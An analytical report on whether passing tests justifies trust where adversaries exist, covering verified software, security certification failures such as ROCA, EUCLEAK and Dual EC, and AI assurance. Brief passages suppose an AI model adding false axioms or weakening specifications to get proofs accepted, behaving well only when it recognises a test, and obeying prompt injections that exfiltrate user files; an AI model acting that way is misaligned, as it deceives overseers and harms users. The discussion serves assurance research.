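In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, hired people to try to take over a working machine. Neither the Csmith tests nor Fonseca's review had included such an attempt. According to DARPA (2025), a "blue team" of researchers first used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code in a hobbyist's quadcopter. They then applied the same techniques to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its software ran on a verified kernel, which kept the software's parts separate and let them communicate only in ways the design permitted.

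According to a magazine report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the red team had six weeks with the aircraft and more access to its computers than real attackers could expect, but could not disrupt its operation. Nextgov's *How Do You Protect a Helicopter From a Hacker?* (2017) describes a practice attack in which the red team infected the helicopter on the ground by plugging in a device, as a dishonest mechanic might. At the end of the programme, the red team attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. The team failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew.

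When the project started, according to the magazine report, a red team could have taken over the helicopter almost as easily as a home Wi-Fi network. The red team's later failures are therefore good evidence that security improved. But the blue team changed several things at once, including the programming languages and the overall design, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from the proofs.

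DARPA says that nobody has hacked the system since. Heiser adds that in 2021 the agency invited visitors at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, to "steal this drone", and nobody compromised the part that ran on seL4.

### Defects in verified cryptographic libraries

Many programs rely on libraries of ready-made code for their encryption. A bug in a library can make a sound cipher useless, so cryptographic code has become one of the main uses of formal verification. In 2026 a public dispute broke out over libcrux, a library by the company Cryspen that includes the lattice standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

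*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) described 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. In one of these, versions of the library for different processors were inconsistent in how they ordered the bytes of a number, so some users of the messenger Signal could not decrypt messages. In another case, a counter could overflow and return to an earlier value, which would make the library reuse a number that must never repeat. The sign-removing function has a similar overflow problem.

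Cryspen replied in February with *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which said that not all of libcrux was verified yet and that its users also had to trust the proof tools, the compilers and any unverified code. The company maintained that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, disputed this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs. The firm also complained that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post critical of Cryspen, places the other four vulnerabilities inside the verified part and quotes Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan as admitting that "we did not do great with these advisories".

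By April, Kobeissi's firm had counted 16 vulnerabilities in six projects. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) sorts them into bugs in unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. If the programmer who wrote the sign-removing function had declared as an axiom that −x is positive whenever x is negative, the proof assistant would have accepted his original proof, and he could have advertised the function as verified with the bug still in it.

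The dispute is partly about what counts as verified code. If an axiom is false, the code can be wrong even if the proof assistant worked correctly. A customer who reads "formally verified" on a website can't tell which axioms the proof relies on or which files it leaves out. Both sides also have a commercial interest, since Kobeissi's firm sells security reviews and Cryspen sells verified software. Still, the decryption failures in Signal were real, and Cryspen acknowledged that the library contained unverified code.

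### AI-written proofs

seL4's proof took about nine times as much work as its design and code, which is one reason why so few programs have one. He, Li and colleagues, in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, name the manual work of writing long proofs as an obstacle to verifying larger systems. They use a language model to search for the proofs automatically. This is a promising use of AI because a proof assistant can reject wrong steps, however convincing they look.

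Language models are quickly getting better at proving theorems about software. In one evaluation, a model proved about 52 percent of 660 important theorems from seL4, up from about 27 percent in earlier attempts. However, people had already done the hard work of formulating these theorems and had proved them all. seL4's proofs are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

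In *Formal Proof with LLMs*, Kaliszyk (2026) reports a larger experiment in mathematics. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote a formal outline of 39 sections of a topology textbook, with placeholders for the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 then filled them in. In 19 active days, with occasional human guidance, the models produced 78,277 lines for Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that the seL4 team used. The seL4 proof is about two and a half times as long and took 20 person-years. The comparison favors the models, because the textbook already contained the definitions and theorems, while the seL4 team had to discover the invariants and repair a kernel that kept changing.

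The textbook sections contained 76 definitions, but the formal version has 182. If one of the additional definitions is wrong, the proof assistant may correctly check a theorem that means something different from the one in the book. Someone still has to compare the statements with what the author intended, as with Anthropic's lattice papers, and a program's specification would need the same comparison. An AI model told to get a proof accepted might also add a false axiom or weaken the specification, so a reviewer would need to inspect the axioms and the specification. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, but the reviewer has to understand what the program is for.

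### Where proofs still need tests

According to Trustworthy Systems, the 2009 proof covered 7,500 of seL4's 8,700 lines of C and none of its 600 lines of assembly, which left about a fifth of the kernel unverified. If the project's record is complete, all the implementation errors found since then were in the unverified code or came from assumptions about hardware and compilers. In CompCert and the three distributed systems, people likewise found bugs in the specifications, the unverified code around the proved part, and the models of the hardware. The main exception is libcrux, where false proofs were reported, so a buyer can't take the label "verified" on trust.

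An attacker will therefore probably look for a way around a good proof, as Spectre's discoverers did with timing. But defenders can also use the proof to work out where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. The seL4 team runs hundreds of tests on every change to its kernel. Many of them check hardware operations that the proofs assume work correctly, and others check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted.

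## Product certification by expert evaluators, and flaws it missed

Few products have a machine-checked proof. People who buy bank-card chips, passports or encryption software usually rely on a certificate instead. An authority issues the certificate after experts have read the design, tested the product and tried to break it. So even in fields with adversaries, people trust products partly because they passed tests, some of which were attacks.

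### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, named after the color of its cover, which set criteria for judging the security of computer systems. It sorted systems into classes from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. For the lower classes, evaluators mostly tested whether features such as passwords worked and looked for obvious ways around them. From class B2 upwards, the developer also had to supply a formal model of the security policy, meaning exact rules about who may read or change what. Class A1 required a formal specification of the design and an argument, with proofs where the tools allowed, that the design obeyed the policy. Developers also had to show that the code matched the specification, but they could do this informally, without proving anything about the code.

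European countries and Canada wrote their own criteria, and in the 1990s they and the United States merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, the scheme whose cost the seL4 team compared with the cost of its proof. Independent laboratories evaluate the products, and national authorities issue the certificates. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, counted 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. They write that an evaluation can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

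The developer states which security claims the evaluators should check and chooses one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Each level adds to the requirements of the one below:

| Level | Main evidence the evaluators examine | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | User guidance, a simple description of the interfaces, and the evaluators' own tests | Basic, using published weaknesses |
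| EAL2 | An outline of the design and the developer's test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | A fuller design, more systematic tests, and controls on how the developer works | Basic |
| EAL4 | A detailed design and the source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | A design in semi-formal notation, such as diagrams with fixed rules | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy and a more strictly structured design | High |
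| EAL7 | A formal specification and a formal high-level design that agree with each other | High |

Developers can exceed a level's requirements in some respects and mark this with a plus sign. Makers of smart-card chips often combine the design evidence required for EAL5 with resistance to the strongest attackers and advertise the result as EAL5+.

Evaluators attack the product at every assurance level. They rate each possible attack by adding points for the time, expertise, equipment, access and inside knowledge it requires. If every attack they find scores above the level's limit, the product passes, even though some of those attacks would work. A certificate therefore means that the evaluators found no attack at or below the limit, but they may have missed one.

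The level also measures how closely the evaluators examined the product, rather than how much protection it gives. Janovsky and colleagues mention a version of Windows that passed at EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. They also cite the criticism that the highest levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the code.

### Validation under FIPS 140

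The US government has a separate standard, FIPS 140, for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information generally have to buy validated modules. A laboratory first gives each algorithm sample inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. It then checks how the module creates, stores and erases keys, who can operate it, and whether it tests itself for faults. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones require protection against someone who opens the casing. Validation mainly checks that the module meets the standard, and involves much less searching for unknown attacks than a Common Criteria evaluation.

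### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers. Anyone may know their product, but nobody should be able to work out the primes from it. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that a library from the German chip maker Infineon produced primes with a hidden pattern. Its chips had passed both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria evaluation at EAL5+. Every prime had the form

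p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is the product of the first n primes, where n depends only on the length of the key (it is 126 for the common 2048-bit keys), so only k and a are secret. In a 256-bit prime, they contain 99 random bits between them.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed this. The numbers were prime, the keys worked, and with 2⁹⁹ possibilities no tester would have seen the same prime twice. But a tester who knew where to look could have found the fault by dividing twenty of the library's primes by 11. M has 11 as a factor, and 65537 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Powers of 65537 can leave only 1 or 10, so the same is true of every prime the library made. Ordinary large primes leave each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often, so the chance that twenty of them would all leave 1 or 10 is about one in a hundred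 trillion.

Nemec and colleagues found the flaw without seeing the library's code, by collecting many keys from smart cards and noticing that the remainders were uneven. Their attack needs only a public key. According to CRoCS's *ROCA* (2017), a page by the researchers' laboratory at Masaryk University, breaking a 2048-bit key takes at most about 140 years of processor time, which would cost $20,000 to $40,000. A thousand processors could do it in under two months.

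The flaw had existed since at least 2012. The researchers found it in January 2017, told Infineon within days, and made it public on 16 October. By then they had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices.

Estonia had issued about 750,000 of the affected identity cards, which its citizens used to sign documents and log in to public services. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains that the government could not just switch the cards off, because some services accepted nothing else, and replacing them all would have taken a long time. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that the government blocked the affected cards' certificates on 3 November 2017 and issued new ones. Officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

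In an Estonian talk that November, Ansper (2017) asked how such a flaw could slip through certification. He answered on his slide that certificates do not show a product to be secure against all known and unknown threats. Nemec and colleagues gave a more specific reason, writing that Infineon provided the library for certification only in compiled form, without the source code. This is surprising, because evaluators are supposed to see source code from EAL4 upwards. They may have meant evaluations of finished products, whose makers had received the library from Infineon in that form.

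They also objected to the points system. An attack scores higher if the attacker needs design information that is hard to get, so a developer can improve a product's rating by keeping its design secret. The cr.yp.to blog (2017) quotes their complaint that certification "rewards" secrecy, and adds that Infineon's method of generating primes had apparently never undergone public review.

### EUCLEAK and eighty evaluations

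In 2017 CRoCS suggested that owners of affected chips could switch from RSA to elliptic-curve keys, in which it had found no weakness. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) described a flaw in how Infineon's library made elliptic-curve signatures.

For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number k. The signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. Anyone who learns k can combine it with them and with h, a hash of the signed message, to calculate the owner's permanent key:

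d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N,

where N is a public constant. The chip therefore has to hide k completely. To make a signature, it has to compute the inverse of k, and Infineon's library did this by a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. The library first multiplied k by a random number to disguise it, but that number was too small. With a probe held over the chip, Roche could measure the timing from its electromagnetic signals and work out the key.

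An attacker must have the device for a few minutes, open its case, and use equipment that cost Roche roughly €10,000, not counting a more expensive oscilloscope that he thought unnecessary. Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts, and suspected that it applied to every Infineon security chip running the library. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but it had a working fix by July 2024. Owners of older YubiKeys can't install a fix because the device's software can't be changed. Roche still advised people to keep using them, since password theft is a much more common danger than someone borrowing and opening the device.

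He estimated that the flaw was more than 14 years old. Between 2010 and 2024, the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 evaluations, all at the top two of the five grades for resistance to attack. If each evaluation had independently had a 10 percent chance of exposing the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been about 1 in 4,600. Either the chance per evaluation was much lower, or the evaluations were far from independent. The second explanation is plausible, because the evaluations covered related chips with versions of the same library, and laboratories that use similar methods tend to overlook the same things.

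Roche spent two years on the project, with long breaks, and gave up on it once. A laboratory with a deadline and a fixed fee might have stopped earlier. When he noticed that the time the operation took varied, he didn't yet know whether anyone could exploit it. An evaluator might have seen the same variation and judged an attack too difficult.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the required constants

ROCA and EUCLEAK were flaws in products, but in the third case the suspected flaw was in the standard that laboratories checked products against. The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied NIST with Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a method of producing random-looking numbers for keys. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts its history.

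The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible. From its secret state s, the generator computes two values:

new state = x(sP) and output = x(sQ),

where x means the point's first coordinate. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. He can recover the point sQ from an output, after guessing 16 bits that the generator leaves out, and multiply it by d. This gives him sP, and so the new state, from which he can predict everything the generator will produce. Nobody without d can do this, and statistical tests of the output can't show whether anyone has it.

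Outside cryptographers objected before and after NIST adopted the method in June 2006. In March 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen showed that its output was measurably biased, and in May two Dutch researchers called it insecure. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the possible back door. Schneier advised people never to use the method. NIST replied to him that it had "no evidence" that anyone had the secret numbers and that it would not withdraw the method.

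In September 2013, newspapers reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm the back door in Dual EC. NIST's list showed the method in dozens of commercial libraries, although most cryptographers had assumed that nobody used it. It was the default in RSA Security's BSAFE library, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default.

FIPS validation made the problem worse, because the laboratories checked that products used P and Q, the exact constants that critics suspected. NIST's standard explained how a developer who distrusted P and Q could generate new points, but a product that used them could not be validated. Validation also did not reliably show that the method worked. A validated version of the OpenSSL library failed its own self-test whenever someone set it to use Dual EC, so probably nobody used Dual EC in that version.

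Richard George, the NSA's former technical director for information assurance, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the method for its own use and expected nobody else to choose anything so slow. He also said that nobody had shown an attack to be practical. By then, Bernstein, Lange and other researchers had replaced the points in several libraries with ones whose d they knew, and recovered keys from web connections, which took from seconds to about three hours. Their work showed that the back door would work for anyone who had d for the original points, but not whether the NSA had kept that d, which nobody has published.

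Public reviewers had found this problem by 2007, but the standard and the validated products stayed in use for another six years. Findings like this improve security only if the people who issue certificates act on them.

### AI models and long-reviewed code

Evaluators can read only as much code as their time allows, and AI models have greatly reduced the effort that reading takes. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had been able to find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software its researchers tried it on, including several major cryptographic libraries. The faults in those libraries were programmers' mistakes in implementing sound algorithms, unlike the weakness the model found in the mathematics of HAWK.

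Major cryptographic libraries receive more expert attention than most software, yet earlier reviewers had evidently missed faults that a patient reader could find. FIPS tests might miss such faults too, since a program can give the right answer for every sample input and fail on a malformed one. Earlier review may still have removed many faults, but nobody knows how many. Anthropic was also describing its own product, and "almost every" does not indicate the number or severity of the faults.

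Finding flaws faster also makes certification harder. Anthropic says people already struggle to check and repair all the bugs that models find. A certificate covers one fixed version of a product, so a repair may require a new evaluation, although the Common Criteria have a shorter procedure for small changes. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's security agency apparently had to be recertified after Roche's discovery. Until a new certificate is issued, an organisation that must buy certified products may have to keep a version with a known flaw.

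### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases show that a product can have a serious flaw even after passing the most demanding evaluations, but they don't show how often this happens. When an evaluator finds a flaw, the developer usually fixes it before the product goes on sale, without the public hearing of it, so a list of known cases makes certification look worse than it is. Missed flaws that nobody has discovered yet have the opposite effect. It is also unclear what to count as a failure, since EUCLEAK could be one or about 80.

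To look beyond individual cases, Janovsky and colleagues used a program to match certified products with a public database of vulnerabilities. When they checked a sample by hand, nearly 90 percent of the matches were correct. Some certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that those requirements help, but the database contains only flaws that somebody found and reported, so a product that nobody outside the laboratory has examined will look as secure as one that really is.

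Outsiders found all three flaws with less access than the evaluators could have had. Nemec and colleagues had only keys, Roche had devices that anyone could buy, and Shumow and Ferguson had a published standard. But outsiders choose what to study and may ignore a dull product for years, while a laboratory has to examine whatever a developer submits. Evaluators can also use source code that outsiders can't see. When Infineon offered Roche a repaired chip to test, he declined because he could hardly confirm the repair without the source code, and he left that to the certification laboratories, which would have it.

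## Does the refusal to rely on tests depend on an adversary?

Buyers of certified chips rely partly on tests, even though they expect criminals to attack those chips. This is awkward for people who defend the testing argument by pointing to adversaries. They need the strong claim that tests are enough where nature is the only source of failure, but not where someone is looking for flaws. If true, that claim would answer the objection that the testing argument proves too much. People could go on trusting bridges, drugs and aircraft because they passed tests, and would ask for more only where there might be an attacker.

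Schneier came close to the strong claim in 1999, when he dismissed trials by ordinary users as a way to find security flaws. But he did not say that tests are enough for safety, and he also said that security engineering resembles safety engineering in many ways.

*Schneider on Security* gives a reason for treating attackers separately from natural causes of failure. Attackers respond to incentives, whereas earthquakes, thunderstorms and stray particles that hit computer chips cause failures at rates nobody can control. The essay also warns against assuming that Byzantine fault tolerance is enough to resist attack. This method runs several copies of a program so that the group still gives correct answers when a few copies fail in any way, even by sending false messages. Four copies can tolerate one faulty copy. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and they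 fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same day is about 6 in a million. But if all four run the same software, an attacker who knows how to take over one can take over the others.

This shows that an adversary can make a large difference. The strong claim needs more, namely that the adversary makes all the difference.

### Refusing to rely on tests without an adversary

Nuclear weapon accidents show that the refusal to rely on tests doesn't always depend on an adversary. Fire and lightning have no intentions, yet Sandia's engineers refused to treat the accident record as proof of safety. Weaver notes that others had an argument for leaving the designs alone, since no weapon had ever gone off by mistake. He compares the engineers' reasoning with that of the physicist Richard Feynman, who wrote after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 that surviving one round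 of Russian roulette is little comfort in the next. Feynman made an exception for dangers that engineers completely understand.

The engineers still ran tests. Sandia's *Sled track simulates high-speed accident in B61-12 test* describes how they sent a mock bomb down a 10,000-foot rocket track, nose-first into a wall of steel and concrete. Passing one crash test would be almost no evidence that a weapon meets a one-in-a-million limit. The engineers ran the test to examine the safety features and learn how a weapon responds to an accident.

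The Walske criteria cover only malfunctions and accidents, and the military handles deliberate misuse under separate requirements, so a defender of the strong claim can't support it by pointing out that thieves and saboteurs threaten nuclear weapons too. Donnell's advice to plan for the worst possible accident is much like imagining an adversary, but this similarity gives the claim little support. The engineers imagine an enemy because they can't accept even a very rare failure, and they would have the same reason if the weapons had no enemies.

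Aircraft are a more damaging case because they aren't trusted on tests alone, yet critics of the testing argument use them as an example of something that is. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that manufacturers test new materials exhaustively, using samples from many batches, but must also show through failure analysis that the chance of losing the aircraft through one failure or a combination of failures is one in a billion or less. Like the limit for flight computers, this is far too low for test flights alone to establish.

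Tests can also mislead aircraft makers when nobody is trying to cause a failure. Boeing pressurised a section of 737 fuselage 150,000 times without producing major cracks. In 1988 a large piece of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 that had made about 90,000 flights, and a flight attendant died. The test had run quickly in a facility, while the aircraft had flown for 19 years, much of that time in warm, salty air that helped weaken its glued joints. *Anatomy of a disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses the accident to challenge the idea that every such failure results from an error and could in principle be foreseen.

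Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that engineers can't use tests and models to establish the near-perfect reliability people expect of the most dangerous technologies, although jetliners do seem to achieve it. Part of the explanation may be that the industry learns from its crashes. Schneier wrote in 1997 that investigators publish what went wrong after a plane crash, whereas banks usually cover up electronic break-ins. After a crash, engineers can correct thousands of other aircraft. Weapons engineers can't plan to learn from accidental nuclear explosions in the same way.

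*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which fits these cases better than the distinction between nature and an attacker. Hardware parts often fail at random, for example because of radiation, and engineers can measure how often. Software fails systematically. A design mistake causes the same failure whenever the conditions for it arise, and only a change to the design removes it. Software safety standards therefore require more rigorous development methods as the danger grows, instead of relying on a measured failure rate, and they apply whether or not anyone is attacking the system.

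### Relying on tests despite an adversary

The presence of an adversary does not always stop people from relying on tests. Criminals attack office programs, phone apps and online shops every day, yet most makers of this software still release it after testing mainly whether it works, and fix security flaws as people report them. In 1999, Schneier described how a company puts its product on the market, and outside experts then find the flaws and tell the *New York Times*. He called this "not terribly useful", but admitted that it had become the industry's practice.

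Some of these companies are surely making a mistake, and a mistaken practice proves nothing about whether tests are enough. But it can be reasonable to accept that a few attacks will succeed. People counterfeit cash and alter cheques, as Schneier pointed out, and these systems survive because they are worth more than the losses. Suppose an online shop loses €5,000 a year to fraud, and an expert evaluation that would end the fraud costs €200,000. The evaluation would take 40 years to pay for itself.

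Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers, calls this standard "sufficient correctness". People can often handle or even ignore a failure for less than it would cost to prevent it. Shaw argues that engineers should require more confidence as the consequences of failure grow and as a system becomes more automated, because automation makes it less likely that a person will notice a problem and step in. An attacker can affect both the consequences and the chance that someone notices, but both matter even without an attacker.

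Repairs also have to come quickly enough. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. Shaw reports that engineers distributed a fix within hours, but that people had to restart many of the machines by hand, and estimates of the damage exceeded $5 billion. As Shaw summarizes it, the company first explained that it had validated its code in February and had now released only data. No attacker was involved. The tests had covered the program but not the new file, and the damage had spread before the repair could reach the machines.

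### Four conditions that explain the cases better

Whether a clean test record is enough seems to depend on four conditions: how rare failures have to be, whether someone can repair the system in time, whether the tests resemble real use, and how well engineers understand the system. This list is an inference from the cases. Several authors argue for individual conditions, but none proposes all four.

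The required failure rate matters because n clean tests show only that the rate is probably below 3/n. How much harm this could allow depends partly on the speed of repair. If people use a product u times a day and its maker needs t days to fix a fault, the expected number of failures before the repair is probably below

3ut/n.

Suppose a product has passed 30,000 tests, people use it 100,000 times a day, and a repair takes ten days. The limit is then 100 failures during those ten days. Most users would put up with that from a photo editor if each failure lost someone's latest changes, but nobody would accept it from a hospital pump if each failure killed a patient. The test record is the same in both cases, and neither product has an adversary.

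The formula is valid only if the tests resemble real use. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) argues more generally that an argument for trusting a system is useful only in the environment, and under the assumptions about faults and threats, for which engineers made it. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. The risk from early nuclear weapons also depended on conditions. Weaver cites a military study that put the chance of an accidental explosion at one in ten million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, it put the chance of a hydrogen bomb going off within a decade at one in five.

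Understanding lets engineers draw conclusions about conditions they haven't tested, so they can learn a lot about a bridge from one heavy test load. *Safe AI* (2022) argues that designers can't become confident that failures are rare by looking only at failures, and have to build a positive case for their rarity. But experts can overestimate their understanding. Partly because of simulations, physicists at Livermore hoped to ignite a fusion capsule by 2012, but their experiments fell short until December 2022.

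Tests can also be enough when understanding is poor. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked. They could do so because many patients had already received the drugs, later patients were much like them, and the benefit was worth a measurable risk.

| Case | Adversary? | How rare must failure be? | Repair in time? | Do tests resemble use? | Well understood? | Do people rely mainly on tests? |
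|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo editor | Yes | Not very | Usually | Only honest use | Partly | Yes |
| New drug | No | Depends on the benefit | Partly | Mostly | Often not | Yes |
| Bridge | Rarely | Very | Often | Yes, or harsher | Yes | Partly |
| Flight computer | Rarely | Extremely | Not in flight | Partly | Partly | No |
| Weapon in a fire or crash | No | Extremely | No | Only a few accidents | Better since ENDS | No |
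| Cipher for state secrets | Yes | Extremely | Not for recorded messages | No | Partly | No |

Whether a system has an adversary (second column) does not predict whether people rely on tests for it (last column). The photo editor has an adversary, but people rely on tests for it, while the weapon in a fire has none and engineers refuse to. The other four columns together are a better predictor. People rely on tests for the editor because its failures do little harm and its maker can repair it. They rely on tests for the drug because the trials resemble its use and patients accept some risk. For the bridge, engineers need far more reliability than tests alone could show, and they get the remaining assurance from their knowledge of structures. The proves-too-much objection is therefore partly mistaken about its own examples, since people don't trust bridges or aircraft on tests alone.

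The table illustrates the explanation but does not prove it, because it is easy to find some pattern with six hand-picked cases and four conditions. The conditions also describe when people have good reason to refuse to rely on tests, which is not always when they do refuse. For example, the military reassured the public after weapon accidents before engineers knew what a fire would do to the wiring.

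### How an adversary makes several conditions worse

An adversary is a good warning sign because he usually worsens several of these conditions at once. He chooses inputs the testers did not expect, so their tests no longer resemble real use. Anderson and Needham describe prepaid electricity meters that customers topped up with tokens from a shop. The designers protected the amount of money recorded on a token but not the price of electricity. Anyone who could change the price to a fraction of a cent per unit could keep a meter running almost forever. A worn token would hardly ever cause that change, but someone who wanted free electricity would have a reason to look for it.

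The attacker also makes the measured failure rate irrelevant. In the example above, 30,000 clean tests limited the expected failures to 100 in a million uses. An attacker who finds the faulty input and can send it to every user could cause a million failures. He may also keep the fault secret, so the ten days for a repair don't begin until somebody else notices it. He looks for assumptions that the designers never checked, so a gap in their understanding is more dangerous than if only chance could expose it.

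The attacker's opportunities determine how much worse the conditions become. Schneier compares a slot machine on a casino floor with one that the casino lends to a player for a month, promising to pay whatever the machine shows when he returns it. The machine and the player's motive are the same in both cases, but guards and cameras on the casino floor would catch anyone who tried to drill into the machine, while at home the player can work on it unobserved. The casino could therefore reasonably trust a tested machine on its own floor and refuse to trust it in a player's house.

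The same conditions matter with and without an attacker, which may be why Anderson and Needham hoped that lessons from programming against malicious interference would also help programmers deal with accidental faults. *AI safety mindset* suggests a similar link for AI. It compares the difficulty of designing a very capable system that does not become an adversary with the difficulty cryptographers have in defending against one.

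### The charge of a double standard

The reply from adversarial fields faces a second objection, which does not depend on why they refuse to rely on tests. None of these fields has full verification. Cryptographers rely on mathematical problems that may turn out to be easy. The proofs of seL4 assume that the processor works as described, and expert evaluators have certified chips with serious flaws. Weaver reports that Sandia had concluded by 1957 that nuclear weapons could never be completely safe, and that a country that owned them was "playing percentages". The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who advised the Pentagon, expected an accidental nuclear explosion some day because people can't build anything infallible. According to this objection, someone applies a double standard if they use encrypted banking and accept the nuclear arsenal but demand that AI developers prove their systems safe.

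Some AI safety researchers have made much the same point. They observe that specialists in military and information security, who are used to intelligent opponents, weigh costs and benefits and try to make the most serious attacks more expensive, rather than looking for solutions that make every failure impossible. The researchers add that insisting on perfection can reduce safety. Raising reliability from 99.9 to 99.99 percent prevents nine failures in ten, and people who will accept only a proof may neglect such improvements.

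The double-standard argument succeeds against a demand for proof. But it doesn't entitle AI developers to rely on clean tests alone, because the fields that lack proof don't rely on them alone either. To differing degrees, those fields also use stated assumptions, independent attack, margins and planned replacement. The individual practices come from named authors and the fields themselves, but combining them into an answer to the argument is this report's inference.

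Anderson and Needham's central rule is that designers should be explicit about their goals, their starting assumptions and any property of an algorithm that an attacker could use. They found that most of the work of checking a protocol with formal logic was writing the protocol down precisely, and that any bug was usually obvious once they had done so. Designers can therefore get much of the benefit of a proof by preparing for one, even if they never complete it.

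People in these fields accept some tests, since independent attack is a kind of test, but they reject a clean record from people who had little chance of finding the flaw. Schneier would not take on "black box" work, in which a client hands over only the finished product, because he would waste time rediscovering what he could have read in the design documents.

Schneier advised designers to assume that their adversaries are better than they really are and to build in a margin of security beyond what they need today. In 1997 he also doubted that companies would have time to upgrade large systems in the field, because thousands of people can exploit a flaw once somebody describes it on the internet. Schneier (1999), in *Risks of Relying on Cryptography*, nevertheless told designers to make upgrades possible, since it was a matter of "when" and not "if" someone would find a flaw. The two pieces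 of advice are compatible, because a margin gives defenders time and a replacement plan lets them use it. Cryptographers follow both when they pair two ciphers and keep each replaceable.

The electronic door lock with the forgotten maintenance code shows how such evidence differs from a clean record. One manufacturer reports only that a billion random numbers failed to open its lock. A competitor publishes its lock's program and claims that exactly one number opens the lock and that nobody can try more than one number a second. The competitor also pays strangers to look for exceptions to these claims, makes the number longer than necessary, and makes the program easy to replace. A stranger who read the program would probably have found a forgotten code, and the owner knows which assumptions would have to fail before someone could open the lock. This does not prove that the house is secure,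 since a burglar can still break a window.

Not every field can provide all four kinds of evidence. Weapons engineers keep their designs secret, so only people with security clearance can criticise them in detail, and nobody can replace a safety switch during a fire. The engineers compensate with independent safeguards such as strong links and weak links. An AI developer who couldn't supply one kind of evidence could likewise still have a good case if the other kinds made up for it.

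Khlaaf questions whether security is the right field to learn from. Safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers try to protect the system from hostile surroundings. Khlaaf therefore considers safety methods more suitable for studying the harm an AI model might do. This objection does not seriously weaken the case against relying on tests, because the engineers who work on weapon accidents and flight computers also refuse to rely on them, and their concern is the harm a system may do to people around it.

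The answer to the double-standard argument also means that people who demand full verification of AI can't cite cryptographers, weapons engineers or the builders of verified software in support, because none of them has full verification. They would have to argue for a new standard based on the stakes, and they may have a good argument. For instance, an AI failure could be so large and irreversible that the evidence accepted for a warhead would not be enough.

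Aiming for a proof is easier to defend than demanding one. When the AI safety researchers published their remarks on information security, a reader objected that cryptographers had made valuable progress by seeking rigorous guarantees under stated assumptions. The researchers agreed that encryption lends itself to proofs, but answered that a proof about an algorithm does not keep anyone's keys private. Both points are consistent with practice in these fields, where specialists prove what they can, state their assumptions, and use other evidence for the rest. They have no general rule for how much other evidence is enough.

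## How far AI systems fit these standards

An AI developer may face two kinds of adversary. Outsiders may look for prompts that make the model do harm. The model itself may also behave well when it recognises a test and badly in real use, so good test results would be misleading even if no outsider attacked it.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Outsiders mostly use jailbreaks and prompt injections to attack AI systems. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to give help that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for an honest user. The model then acts against that user, for example by sending out private files.

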